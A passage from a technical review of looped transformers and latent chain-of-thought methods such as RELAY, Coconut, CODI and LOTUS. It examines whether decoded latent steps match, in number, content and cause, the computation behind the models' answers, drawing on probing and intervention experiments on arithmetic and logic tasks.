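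A chain can contain wrong steps and still reach the right answer. This happens easily in the subsequence task, where the answer is the largest number anywhere in the chain. At length 101, the eleventh round adds only one new length, which often leaves the maximum unchanged. A filter that checks only answers would then accept the chain even if its last round were wrong.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the looped model's chains. The ordinary model built up its own data in five phases, each slightly longer than the last, and stopped at 20 operators, 35 letters and 105 numbers. The looped model's chains went up to 25, 40 and 120, so poor results at the longest lengths may partly reflect a lack of examples. The main text also describes the fine-tuning settings as identical, but the appendix lists different learning rates and task weights. The token accuracies do not depend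 on the fine-tuning of the final model, and they show directly that the looped model's chains were better.

### Teaching an ordinary model to write the chains

In stage II, the trained looped model solves problems longer than those in the original data, and its decoded rounds serve as the written solutions. Yu and colleagues mix these examples with shorter problems from the original data and continue training the ordinary model on the mixture, which has 100,000 examples per task. For arithmetic, about 57% of the examples are new, longer problems.

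The ordinary model improved greatly on long problems and in some cases slightly outperformed the looped model used to train it. It learned to write longer correct chains without any change to its architecture.

The ordinary model did not acquire a pairing between written and internal steps, because only text passes from one model to the other. It still makes one pass per token, including six for the first round of the running example, and no single state represents "6+6÷3". Its training also doesn't penalize hidden states that fail to represent a particular round. Its text may or may not be faithful, as with any other model that writes its reasoning.

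In the ordinary model, changing a written 6 to an 8 could change the rest of the solution. The looped model never receives its decoded rounds as input, so the same change in the reading head's output would not affect the next state or the answer. Removing the head after training would not affect them either.

### How much of the match the designer chooses

The preprint by Yu and colleagues describes the looped model with step supervision as "both accurate and interpretable", and the conference version makes the same claim in slightly different words. The model is easier to follow than one that gives only an answer, but several features of the match come from the experimenters' choices, so they reveal little about how the model would otherwise solve the problem.

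One of these choices is the number of iterations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this number is hard to set outside structured tasks, since a translation or a summary has no obvious number of steps. Too few iterations could leave the reasoning incomplete, and extra ones could be redundant.

The researchers also chose the size of a step. They adopted the dataset's convention of ten numbers per round to suit the model's structure. With five numbers per round, a list of 105 numbers would need 21 iterations, and with twenty it would need six. Each version could produce a one-to-one match between written steps and iterations, but with a different chain.

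Arithmetic also allows several chains. One of the paper's examples, (6+9)÷(7+2×5−4×3), has six operators and six rounds, each of which carries out one operation. But 6+9, 2×5 and 4×3 don't depend on one another, so a chain could do all three in its first round:

15÷(7+10−12) → 15÷(17−12) → 15÷5 → 3

This chain has four rounds and is just as correct. If the training data had used it, L_iter would have rewarded a model for matching these rounds instead.

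Models can also learn to take about one step per iteration without any written steps to match. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small looped transformers a list of links that join 16 nodes in a circle, and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. They trained the models without targets for intermediate nodes, then used linear probes to find when each node became decodable. On eight-hop problems, models with eight iterations advanced by roughly one hop per iteration. With 16 iterations, two of the three models they examined did the same and finished early. Models with four iterations made several hops per iteration.

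RELAY gives its model exactly as many iterations as the chain has rounds, which may by itself encourage one step per iteration. Yu and colleagues did not decode the states of their plain looped model, so they can't separate the effect of the supervision from that of the iteration count.

Tying each written step to a fixed iteration may not be the best form of supervision. *TraceViT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped model on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, with correct intermediate grids as targets. The loss requires the model to go through the grids in order but lets it spend several iterations on a single grid. With three grids and six iterations, it might spend two iterations on each, or one on each of the first two and four on the last. This version solved 65.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.4% for one that assigned grids to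 iterations at fixed intervals, a difference of only about four puzzles out of 400. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, a model supervised at every iteration likewise scored slightly lower than one supervised after the last iteration, at 68.2% against 70.0%.

### What happens within a round

Even where iterations match written steps, the match doesn't extend to the order of symbols within a step. A person reads "6+6÷3" from left to right, and an ordinary model writes it in that order, but the reading head predicts all the symbols at once.

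In the subsequence task, this hides part of the reasoning. The entry for 161 in the example is 7 because the entry for 159 is 6, and the entry for 167 is 8 because the entry for 161 is 7. The written chain gives these results one after another, but the looped model has to produce them all within one iteration of three layers, and the decoded round does not show how. The same problem arises in a row of the edit distance table, because each entry can depend on the one to its left.

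The decoded round can also omit information the model needs. In arithmetic, "6+6÷3" contains everything required to finish the problem. In the subsequence task, the first round contains only the lengths 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5. The entry for 159 depends on which earlier numbers were smaller than 159, but the round doesn't contain those numbers. RELAY's model is a carry loop, so its hidden states must retain them. A list of 105 numbers fills more than 100 positions, but the target for each round covers only the last 12. In the edit distance task, the hidden states must also preserve both strings, since the rows of the table contain no letters.

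So in two of the three tasks, the state must hold more than its decoded text. In arithmetic it doesn't have to, but it can. e_1 has eight positions of 256 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers in total, and the target only requires that seven tokens be decodable from them. The state could also hold a copy of the original problem, or results from later rounds, without any penalty.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that it can be difficult for a model's state to hold both the problem and the current partial result. When they added intermediate targets to a model that received the puzzle only at the start, its score fell slightly, from 62.3% to 61.6%. When every iteration also received a summary of the puzzle's examples and of the objects in the current grid, the same targets raised the score from 63.9% to 65.5%. They hypothesize that supervision makes the state retain more of the current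 partial result and less of the problem. But the initial drop is only about three puzzles, and RELAY's model evidently kept enough of the problem to solve long lists.

### Whether later iterations use the decoded step

Neither version of the RELAY paper reports an experiment that changes a hidden state, such as the partial swap that should turn the running example's answer from 8 into 10. The experiments therefore establish a match in number and content, but did not test for a match in cause.

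There is some indirect reason to expect that the model computes with the expression decoded from its state. The same block runs in every iteration, so a rule such as "carry out the next operation" would work throughout the loop and extend to longer problems. A model that applied this rule to the decoded expression would produce the results that Yu and colleagues observed, but so would a model that stored the expression only for the reading head to decode and did its arithmetic elsewhere in the state.

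*DiscoLoop* gives an example of a readable state that the next iteration cannot use properly. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer to answer questions such as "Who is the wife of Alice's son?" by combining two facts, that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. The first of two iterations should find Bob, and the second should find Carol. The model learned individual facts about two groups of people or things, but its training included two-step questions about only one group.

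On two-step questions about the other group, the model's output layer gave the correct intermediate name a probability of 1.000 after the first iteration, but the final answer was correct only 8.3% of the time. Fu and colleagues then mixed the state at that position with the standard embedding of the name they had just decoded. With a roughly equal mixture, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without further training. The original state therefore contained the intermediate name, but in a form that the second iteration mostly could not use.

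RELAY's model does not show the same failure. Its later rounds and answers are usually correct, so its later iterations must be getting the information they need from somewhere in the state. But the reading head has its own weights, and the *DiscoLoop* result shows why a successful reading is not enough to identify which part of the state those iterations use.

Sesodia and colleagues ran the kind of intervention that RELAY lacks, on their models without step supervision. They took two problems with the same circle of nodes but different starting points. Partway through the loop, they copied the states at two positions near the answer from the second problem's run into the first's. In three of five training runs of an eight-iteration model, nearly every answer on six-hop problems changed to that of the second problem once the states were copied after the second iteration. In the fourth training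 run, this required copying after the sixth iteration. In the fifth, which was less accurate to begin with, the answer changed only about half to two-thirds of the time.

These results show that the copied states affect the answer, but not that the model uses the node decoded from them. The states could instead carry the second problem's starting point or part of its solution. Sesodia and colleagues therefore tried a stricter version in which the two problems also had different circles. If the copied states held only the node reached so far, the model should continue from that node around its own circle and usually reach an answer that matched neither original problem's. This happened no more often than chance in four of the five runs, and at most 19% of the time in the other.

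One of their models with 16 iterations also answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, even though a linear probe could never decode hops 2 to 7. RELAY's supervision is designed to keep such steps readable. But the failed swaps came from models whose intermediate nodes were mostly readable, so readable steps would not by themselves make a model pass the stricter test.

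## Tying blocks of hidden states to written steps

RELAY ties each written step to an iteration. Other methods tie it to a position in the sequence by reserving one or more latent tokens for each step. The position doesn't determine which iteration computes the step, because a looped model can update all the reserved positions in every iteration.

### How earlier methods train latent tokens

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut. They start with a model that writes out its reasoning and remove the text in stages. Each stage replaces one more written step with c latent tokens. With c = 1, the running example would go through these stages:

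| Stage | What comes between the problem and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | "6+6÷3", "6+2", "8" |
| 1 | latent token, "6+2", "8" |
| 2 | latent token, latent token, "8" |
| 3 | latent token, latent token, latent token |

The first latent token replaces "6+6÷3", but Hao and colleagues point out that their objective rewards it for helping the model predict the reasoning that follows, not for encoding the expression it replaced. In stage 1 the next text is "6+2", so a latent token that encoded "6+2" would do at least as well as one that encoded "6+6÷3". By stage 3 only the answer is left to predict.

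Shen, Yan and colleagues use the written chain as a guide in *CODI* (2025). One model learns two tasks together. In the teacher task it writes out the chain, and in the student task it goes through latent tokens instead. A third loss pulls the student's hidden state at one key token towards the teacher's:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The key token comes before the answer, and the teacher's state at that token can reflect everything the teacher has written so far. The student may therefore learn to imitate the result of the chain without any latent token representing a particular step.

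*SIM-CoT* (2025), by Wei, Liu and colleagues, adds a target for each latent token. During training, a separate decoder has to produce the text of step k from latent token k. The researchers remove this decoder after training, so it doesn't slow the model down.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) names these differences. In outcome supervision, only the final answer shapes the latent tokens. In trajectory supervision, the latent tokens up to t have to predict later written steps, as in Coconut's middle stages. In space supervision, a decoder has to recover step t from latent token t. Only space supervision directly trains latent tokens to match the content of written steps. Under the weaker kinds, latent tokens can do very little, and *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) cites audits that found high accuracy without latent reasoning.

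Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT produce their latent tokens one after another. SIM-CoT also has to fit a whole written step into a single hidden state.

### One block of positions for each step

In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee reserve several positions for each step and update all the positions in parallel. Their method, LOTUS, places K = 6 blocks of c = 25 latent tokens between the question and the answer, 150 positions in all. The model runs R = 6 iterations over these positions. Each iteration uses an entire pretrained language model, with up to three billion parameters, whereas RELAY repeats a block of only three layers.

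If E holds the learned starting vectors of the 150 positions, the hidden states develop as follows:

h^(0) = f(E | question), and h^(t) = f(E + h^(t−1) | question) for t = 1, …, R

Every iteration can attend to the question, so this is a re-read loop.

The training problems come from GSM8K-Aug, which has about 385,000 grade-school word problems. A typical step is an equation such as "16−7=9", and six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems. The tokens of step i are the targets for block i, one per position, and any leftover positions have no target. If the running example were in the data, the first five positions of block 1 would have to yield "6+6÷3", the first three of block 2 "6+2", and the first of block 3 "8", while the other 141 positions would have no target.

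The step loss compares these targets with the model's own output layer after the last iteration:

L_step = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j CrossEntropy(head(h_{i,j}^(R)), T_{i,j})

T_{i,j} is token j of step i, and N is the number of tokens that have targets. The readout is a logit lens, except that training shapes the hidden states to suit it. RELAY trains a separate reading head for the same purpose.

To compute the answer loss L_ans, the model makes one more pass, in which the answer can attend to the question and to the final states of all 150 positions. The full loss is L_ans + 0.05 L_step. Like RELAY's model, LOTUS never receives the decoded steps as input.

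Fan and colleagues adopt Coconut's staged training. The model begins by writing all its steps, and each epoch turns one more step into a block and adds one more iteration. The final model has six blocks and six iterations because the researchers increase both together. L_step does not itself tie block 3 to iteration 3.

L_step also scores each token independently, which could cause trouble when a problem has several solutions. In the running example, "3×2+2" is as good a first step as "6+6÷3". If the training data contained both equally often, a model could satisfy the loss by giving each token half the probability at its position. Picking the most likely token at each position might then produce "6×2÷3", which belongs to neither solution. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss counteracts this, because the states in all the blocks must together support one correct answer.

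### Accuracy and speed

The main test set is GSM8K, with 1,319 word problems similar to the training data. The next table compares methods built on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Its third column averages results on three other sets of arithmetic problems, and its last column gives the time between reading the question and starting the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | Other problem sets | Reasoning time |
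|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 71.5% | 62.1% | 339 ms |
| LOTUS | 70.0% | 63.9% | 133 ms |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 62.3% | 62.8% | 163 ms |
| CODI | 60.8% | 62.1% | 88 ms |
| Answer without reasoning | 38.3% | 50.4% | – |

LOTUS comes within 1.5 points of written reasoning on GSM8K and takes about 40% of the time. Its lead on the other sets comes mostly from SVAMP, where it scored 75.7% against 71.0%. When the written steps are full sentences, the two methods score almost the same, 68.1% against 68.4%, and LOTUS reasons 6.9 times as fast. Its speed advantage is larger here because an ordinary model has to write every word, while LOTUS still runs six iterations.

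The step loss accounts for only part of this performance. Without it, the same looped model scored 63.3%, slightly more than CODI with SIM-CoT. Assigning steps to blocks added 6.7 points.

A model may not need slots assigned to individual steps to perform as well as one that writes out its reasoning. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, a looped model refines 64 latent slots that together summarise a whole chain, with no slot reserved for any step. It averaged 63.6% on four programming benchmarks, against 63.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. But a model trained only on the answers scored 62.7%, so written reasoning hardly helped on these benchmarks, and matching the score of the model that used it is weak evidence about reasoning.

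### What the blocks contain

Fan and colleagues tested how well the blocks match the gold chain, the reference solution supplied with each problem. They applied the output layer to the hidden state at every assigned position and checked where the gold token ranked among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It ranked first 70.9% of the time and in the top five 85.8%. The model had never seen these questions or their solutions, so it produced this text from the question alone.

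The 70.9% figure is hard to translate into a share of correct steps. It counts formatting marks such as equals signs, which are easier to predict than results. It also counts correct steps as errors if they differ from the gold chain. One test question concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The gold chain has two steps, but the blocks contain a different correct solution in three:

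| Block | Gold step | First equation decoded from the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16−3−4=9 | 3+4=7 |
| 2 | 9×2=18 | 16−7=9 |
| 3 | none | 9×2=18 |
| 4 | none | 18×2=18 |

The model correctly answers 18. Its first three blocks are easy to follow, but a reader who didn't know where to stop would also find a false equation in block 4. Every problem gets six blocks however many steps it needs, so blocks match steps one to one only among the blocks that have targets. The decoded text doesn't reliably show where those blocks end.

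In another example, the decoded steps disagree with the model's answer. A saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of what is left at a third, which leaves her with five. The sixth block contains the correct sequence 5, 10, 12, 18, but the model answers 30. Fan and colleagues describe their readouts as diagnostic and warn that a messy readout can accompany a correct answer.

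#### Steps from solutions the model never saw

Fan and colleagues also checked whether the blocks contain traces of more than one correct solution. They used another language model to find alternative solutions to training questions and kept 341 questions whose alternatives were absent from the training data. They searched all 150 positions for numbers that appear only in the alternative solution. Of these numbers, 64.0% ranked in the top five at one or more positions, and 15.3% ranked first.

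The average scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 93% for numbers unique to the trained solution, 1.4% for those unique to the alternative, and 0.03% for random numbers from other questions. The model clearly gives the alternative numbers more probability than random ones, but this does not show that it works through both solutions. The alternative numbers are often simple products of numbers in the question, and a model might give such products some probability without using them.

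Their positions are also evidence against a second chain running in step with the blocks. In one question, a bus driver drives two hours a day, for three days at 12 km/h and for two days at 9 km/h. The trained solution first adds up the hours at each speed, while the alternative first calculates the daily distances, 2×12=24 and 2×9=18. 24 reaches a probability of 77% at position 142, in the sixth block, which has no target because the trained solution has only five steps. 18 reaches 14% at position 116, in the fifth block, well past its target, "72+36=108". So both numbers appeared where the step loss did not constrain the content, and the 24 from the alternative's first step appeared in the last block.

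#### What each loss contributes

Fan and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two losses and measured how often the gold token could be read from the blocks.

| Losses used in training | Gold token ranked first | Gold token in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Step and answer | 70.9% | 85.8% |
| Answer only | 9.4% | 26.5% |
| Step only | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The weak result for the step loss alone is surprising, since that loss rewards exactly what the test measures. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the absence of the answer loss, which would make the blocks work together. The training settings, which they chose for the combined loss, could also be part of the cause.

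In the comparison of training methods, a looped model trained with only the answer loss solved 63.3% of the problems, although the gold chain is mostly illegible in such a model's blocks. The architecture can therefore solve most of these problems without storing the steps in a form that the output layer can read. The illegible blocks might still contain the steps in another format, or they might contain a different solution. LOTUS's blocks are legible because they were trained to be, and training only for correct answers would not have made them so.

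### Fixing the time as well as the place

By default, LOTUS supervises its blocks only after the last iteration, so the model may finish one step per iteration or improve all six blocks a little each time. Supervising every iteration slightly lowered accuracy. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a variant, LOTUS-aux, in which a separate decoder reads the steps. This decoder is a full-sized copy of the language model and is not used when the model answers questions.

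| Readout used in training | Supervision after every iteration | Supervision after the last iteration only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output layer | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| A separate decoder | 69.9% | 68.4% |

With the separate decoder, supervision after every iteration requires each block to yield its written step after a fixed number of iterations. The decoder reads block 1 after iteration 1, block 2 after iteration 2, and so on. In the running example, block 1 would have to yield "6+6÷3" after one iteration and block 2 "6+2" after two.

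Supervision at every iteration lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with the output layer and raised it by 1.5 points with the decoder. Accuracy should have fallen with both readouts if this supervision conflicted with the model's own way of working, and risen with both if the model needed it to learn. Neither effect is large, since the differences amount to about 24 and 20 test questions, and scores for the default versions varied by about 0.9 points between training runs.

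Fan and colleagues suggest a different reason for each result. Supervising only the last iteration gives early blocks more time to improve. The separate decoder lengthens the path from the loss back to the early iterations, and supervising each iteration shortens it. Both explanations concern how easily the model learns, and neither depends on whether arithmetic naturally proceeds at one step per iteration. Researchers can apparently force a match in time with little downside, but the timing then reflects their choice, as in RELAY.

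Even the strict timetable constrains each block after only one iteration. Block 1 has to be legible after iteration 1, but it then goes through five more iterations with no further penalty on its content, and the answer depends on its final state. Someone who decoded "6+6÷3" after iteration 1 would be reading a state that the model may have changed completely before it answered.

Shortening the loop gives only ambiguous evidence about timing. When Fan and colleagues stopped a trained six-iteration model early, its accuracy rose gradually with the number of iterations:

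| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-iteration model, stopped early | 22.7% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate model trained for this number | – | 14.6% | 23.2% | 52.6% | 68.1% | 70.0% |

The first row is what one would expect if each iteration completed one step and short problems finished early, but it would look similar if every iteration improved every block. In the second row, a model trained for two iterations scored 14.6%, while the six-iteration model stopped after two scored 40.0%, so low accuracy with few iterations is not simply a limit on how much the model can compute. Decoding every block after every iteration, on problems with different numbers of steps, would better separate the two explanations of the first row.

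### Decoding the latent tokens in a separate pass

LOTUS's output layer can show what each position holds only in a fixed format. A language model used as a decoder can describe the contents more fluently, but, like an overly flexible probe, it might solve the problem itself. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by hiding the question from the decoder.

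In their method, a model first reads the question, produces latent tokens one after another, and gives its answer. In a separate pass, the same model receives only the latent tokens and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. Training rewards both correct answers and decoded text that agrees with the gold chain.

For word problems, training has two stages. In the first, each problem gets as many latent tokens as it has written steps, and the model learns to decode each step from its own latent token alone. In the second, every problem gets six latent tokens and the model decodes the full chain from all six together, so the tokens no longer match the steps one to one. Zhao and colleagues found that the one-billion-parameter model scored 42.5% on GSM8K with this fixed number, and 38.4% when the second stage kept the variable number.

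The latent tokens did keep their match to written steps in a model that answers questions about images. Its training data always has three parts: a summary of the question, a description of the image and the reasoning. Each latent token can therefore specialise in one part. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how closely the decoded text resembled the reference text, from 1 to 5. The best versions scored 4.3 for the summary, but only about 3.3 for the description and 3.4 for the reasoning.

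Because the question is hidden from the decoder, any detail specific to the problem must come from the latent tokens, but those tokens may not contain the steps. In the running example, they could hold just the original expression, "3×2+6÷3". The decoder is a complete language model, so it could do the arithmetic itself and write "6+6÷3, 6+2, 8".

The restriction also applies only to the explanation. When the model answers, it can still attend to the question and could ignore the latent tokens. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ship that sails from 1 to 4 p.m. at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded text correctly calculates 4−1=3, 3×10=30 and 30÷6=5, but the model answers 2. They take this as a sign that the decoded text was not the reasoning behind the answer.

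To measure such agreement more broadly, they asked GPT-4o to score how well the decoded text fits the model's answer, from 0 to 1. In one version of the image model, the average was 0.53 for correct answers and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the text reflects the model's reasoning. But a decoder that often solved the problem on its own would produce the same gap even if its text didn't reflect that reasoning, because the text would agree with the model's answer mostly when the answer was correct.

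The model with readable latent tokens was also much less accurate than a model that wrote its reasoning as text. The text model scored 64.1% on GSM8K, though it used more than 150 tokens per question instead of six.

### Passing the readable state on

In LOTUS and in the method of Zhao and colleagues, the model does not use the decoded text to produce its answer. Two other designs include a readable state in the computation itself.

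#### Thoughts that become the next input

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, train a model to reason while it is still reading the question. The question arrives in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small module T writes a short thought in ordinary text. A second module C compresses this text into a fixed-size state, which the model adds to the next chunk near the bottom of the network:

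Z_{i+1} = T(H_i), S_{i+1} = C(Z_{i+1}), and input to chunk i+1 = X_{i+1} + S_{i+1}

H_i is the chunk's hidden state near the top of the network, Z is the text and S is the compressed state. In one example question, a jar holds 17 green jelly beans and twice as many red ones. As soon as the model reads this, it writes "17×2=34". When it later reads that the jar holds 60 beans in total and the rest are blue, it writes "17+34=51" and "60−51=9".

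C receives only the text, so S cannot contain a result that the text leaves out. If an experimenter changed "34" to "36", the next chunk would receive exactly the state it would have received had the model written "36" itself. Editing LOTUS's decoded steps has no such effect.

The text is still not the only route, because later chunks can also attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, including those from which T produced "34". After the edit, the compressed state would contain 36, but the model might still get 34 from the older hidden states. S is therefore not a complete cut, and only an experiment could show which source the model uses.

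Indirect evidence suggests that the model often does use its thoughts. Amos and colleagues trained models to track whether a coin shows heads or tails as someone either flips it or leaves it alone on each turn. The training sequences had at most ten turns, and the test sequences had up to 100. The model with thoughts answered 98.4% correctly. A model that answered directly scored 54.7%, little better than guessing, and one that wrote its chain of thought after reading the question scored 12.4%. On questions that combine two facts, the model with thoughts and the one with written reasoning both scored about 55%. On word problems, the model with thoughts scored 42.2%, against 60.5% for written reasoning, but ran 2.66 times as fast.

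Some of the model's errors on word problems occur because it generates thoughts before it reaches the question. One problem describes a building with 15 floors of eight units, three quarters of them occupied, and then asks for the number of unoccupied units on each floor. By the time the model reaches the question, it has calculated that there are 120 units and that 90 are occupied. It subtracts 90 from 120 and answers 30 instead of 2. This mistake is easy to find in the text because the wrong answer follows directly from the last thought. When Amos and colleagues gave the model its failed problems again with the question at the start, overall accuracy rose to 48.7%.

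The thoughts don't have to pair one-to-one with the chunks. Amos and colleagues used another language model to mark the earliest point in each question where each step becomes possible. Most chunks contain no such point, and the model writes nothing after them. Some contain several, and one thought then combines those steps.

#### Coefficients labelled with words

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, pass on a list of numbers, each labelled with a token from the vocabulary. They build on the Jacobian lens, which gives every token a direction in the hidden states of each layer. Their model reserves eight positions after the question and runs through layers 13 to 28 repeatedly. At the end of each cycle, it approximates the hidden state h at each position as a sum of token directions with coefficients a, none of them negative:

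a = the minimiser of ½‖h − D₂₈a‖² + λ₁‖a‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖a‖²

D₂₈ contains the token directions for layer 28. The λ₁ term drives most coefficients to zero, leaving only some tokens. The model then discards h and builds a new state by applying the same coefficients to the token directions for layer 12, where the next cycle begins.

Every cycle starts from the same stored version of the question, and the question's states cannot attend to the eight positions after it. One cycle's intermediate results can therefore reach the next only through the coefficients. In the work of Amos and colleagues, by contrast, intermediate results can also be passed on without going through the text.

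But the labels may not mean what they appear to. Wu and colleagues don't train the coefficients to represent written steps or assume that the tokens are complete concepts. A large coefficient for "6" might stand for the result of 3×2, the 6 in the original problem, or something that has a similar effect on later states. The model stops once its coefficients hardly change for two cycles in a row, or after eight cycles, so the number of cycles isn't set by the number of written steps.

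The model benefits from passing on its coefficients. With an eight-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 49.5% when the cycles could not read the previous coefficients. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the full method averaged 50.2%, compared with 45.8% for written reasoning with a similar amount of sequential computation. These averages don't show what any individual coefficient means.

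### What each design can guarantee

Some kinds of match follow from how a model is built, and others depend on what it learns. The table covers the guarantees available before anyone tests the trained model.

| Design | Match in number | Match in content | Match in cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | One block per step, for up to six steps, plus unused blocks | None guaranteed, but training rewards it | None, because the decoded text has no effect on the computation |
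| Latent tokens decoded without the question | Only if each step has its own latent token | Problem-specific details must come from the latent tokens, but the decoder may do the arithmetic | None, because the answer can come directly from the question |
| Supervised thinking states | None, because a chunk can produce no steps or several | The passed state comes entirely from the text | Partial, because editing the text changes the passed state, but older hidden states remain available |
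| J-CoT | None | The coefficients are exact, but their labels may mislead | Partial, because intermediate results must pass through the coefficients, but these need not correspond to written steps |

The design by Amos and colleagues passes on text with a clear meaning but leaves a second route open. Wu and colleagues close that route, but their model passes on numbers whose meaning is uncertain. A stricter model could avoid both problems by keeping only the text of each step and discarding all other hidden states. In the running example, its second iteration would start with only "6+6÷3". If someone changed that text to "8+6÷3", the original 3×2 would no longer exist anywhere in the model, so the rest of the calculation would have to start from the 8. The model could still make an arithmetic error or do both remaining operations at once, so the next step might not be "8+2".

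Such a model would also lose much of LOTUS's speed. LOTUS can work on all its blocks at once because no step has to be written out before the next begins. A model that passes on only text has to finish each step before it starts another. Amos and colleagues avoid this delay in training because the gold thoughts are known in advance, so the model can process all the chunks in parallel. But when the model answers a new question, it needs one pass for each chunk that produces a thought and one more to finish.

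## Decoding and intervention tests on models that reason in latent tokens

Coconut and CODI do not train any latent token to represent a particular written step, so only experiments on the trained models can show whether one does. Most of these experiments use small models with six latent tokens, and the problems come from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and ProsQA (logic puzzles with invented words). In a short puzzle of the ProsQA type, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, and the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A written solution goes from dax to wug to blicket. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA so that many links do not lead to the answer and a model has to search.

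### Whether the model needs its latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (one billion). They ended the latent reasoning early, after zero to five tokens, and recorded how many tokens each model needed before its answer stopped changing. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the reasoning of models that write it out. PrOntoQA in the table is a second set of logic puzzles.

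| Base model and problems | Written steps needed | Coconut tokens needed | CODI tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with six. The tokens might still have carried useful information without changing the top answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each one with the average token for its position, which removes any information specific to the problem. This changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the logic puzzles but lowered it by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

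These experiments show where a match in cause is worth looking for, though they do not directly test any of the three kinds of match. If a model answers equally well without its latent tokens, it does not need to carry out the written steps in those tokens.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, confirmed this for four fine-tuned Coconut models, which lost at most one point on ProsQA without their latent tokens. They also tested for a match in content by applying the logit lens at every step of five-step puzzles. In a model that wrote its reasoning, the correct next word in the chain was the strongest candidate at the early steps, and the final answer became the strongest only at the last step. In Coconut, the final answer was the strongest from the beginning. In the puzzle about Rex, "blicket" would be the strongest candidate at every position,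 always ahead of "wug". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer while it processes the question, then copies it through the latent tokens.

Hao and colleagues had interpreted similar readouts as a search in which the model explores several paths and then discards the bad ones. In their readouts, the first latent token spread some probability over several words, and the second concentrated it on one. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, that analysis never identified the most probable word, which was the final answer in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own models.

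Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers with latent tokens from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, with no earlier training on ordinary text. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent tokens and 13.8% without them. Its latent tokens divided their probability between the correct next word and other possible next words, so they held the written step together with alternatives that a written chain would leave out. Using latent tokens therefore does not inevitably produce the early answers seen in the fine-tuned models.

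Even on arithmetic, a model may need latent tokens partly because of how it learned to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained another set of models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent tokens. GPT-2 with Coconut scored 22.4% when answering directly, 22.1% with latent tokens and 41.3% with written reasoning. Across the four models trained this way, latent tokens changed arithmetic accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with a direct answer. A model that has only ever answered after latent tokens does some of its computation in them, but a model can apparently do much of that computation during its ordinary processing of the question.

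### Searching the latent tokens for a known solution

Since the arithmetic models do use their latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked there for the gold chain. One problem concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold chain is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and the logit lens found these numbers among the ten most likely tokens:

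| Internal state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the gold chain | 3, 10 | 30 | none | 5, 8 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

There are seven states because the model feeds the first six back as latent tokens and computes a seventh at the last of these tokens. The three results appear in the written order, at states 1, 4 and 6, each after the numbers that produce it. The states don't match the written steps one to one, since 30 appears at the second state rather than the second result. Training replaced each written step with two latent tokens, but the results are not always two states apart. The second comes three states after the first, and the third comes two states after the second.

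Dilgren and Wiegreffe automate the search by working backwards from the answer. They look in earlier states for the two numbers that produce it, then for the numbers that produce those, until they have accounted for the whole chain. The search ignores arithmetic signs because the logit lens rarely shows them. It tests for a match in content and does not require step t to appear at state t. The next table gives its success rate on problems that the models answered correctly.

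| What counts as finding a chain | Coconut on GPT-2 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The original gold chain, with every number decoded | 54% | – |
| Any known correct chain, with every number decoded | 65% | 8–17% |
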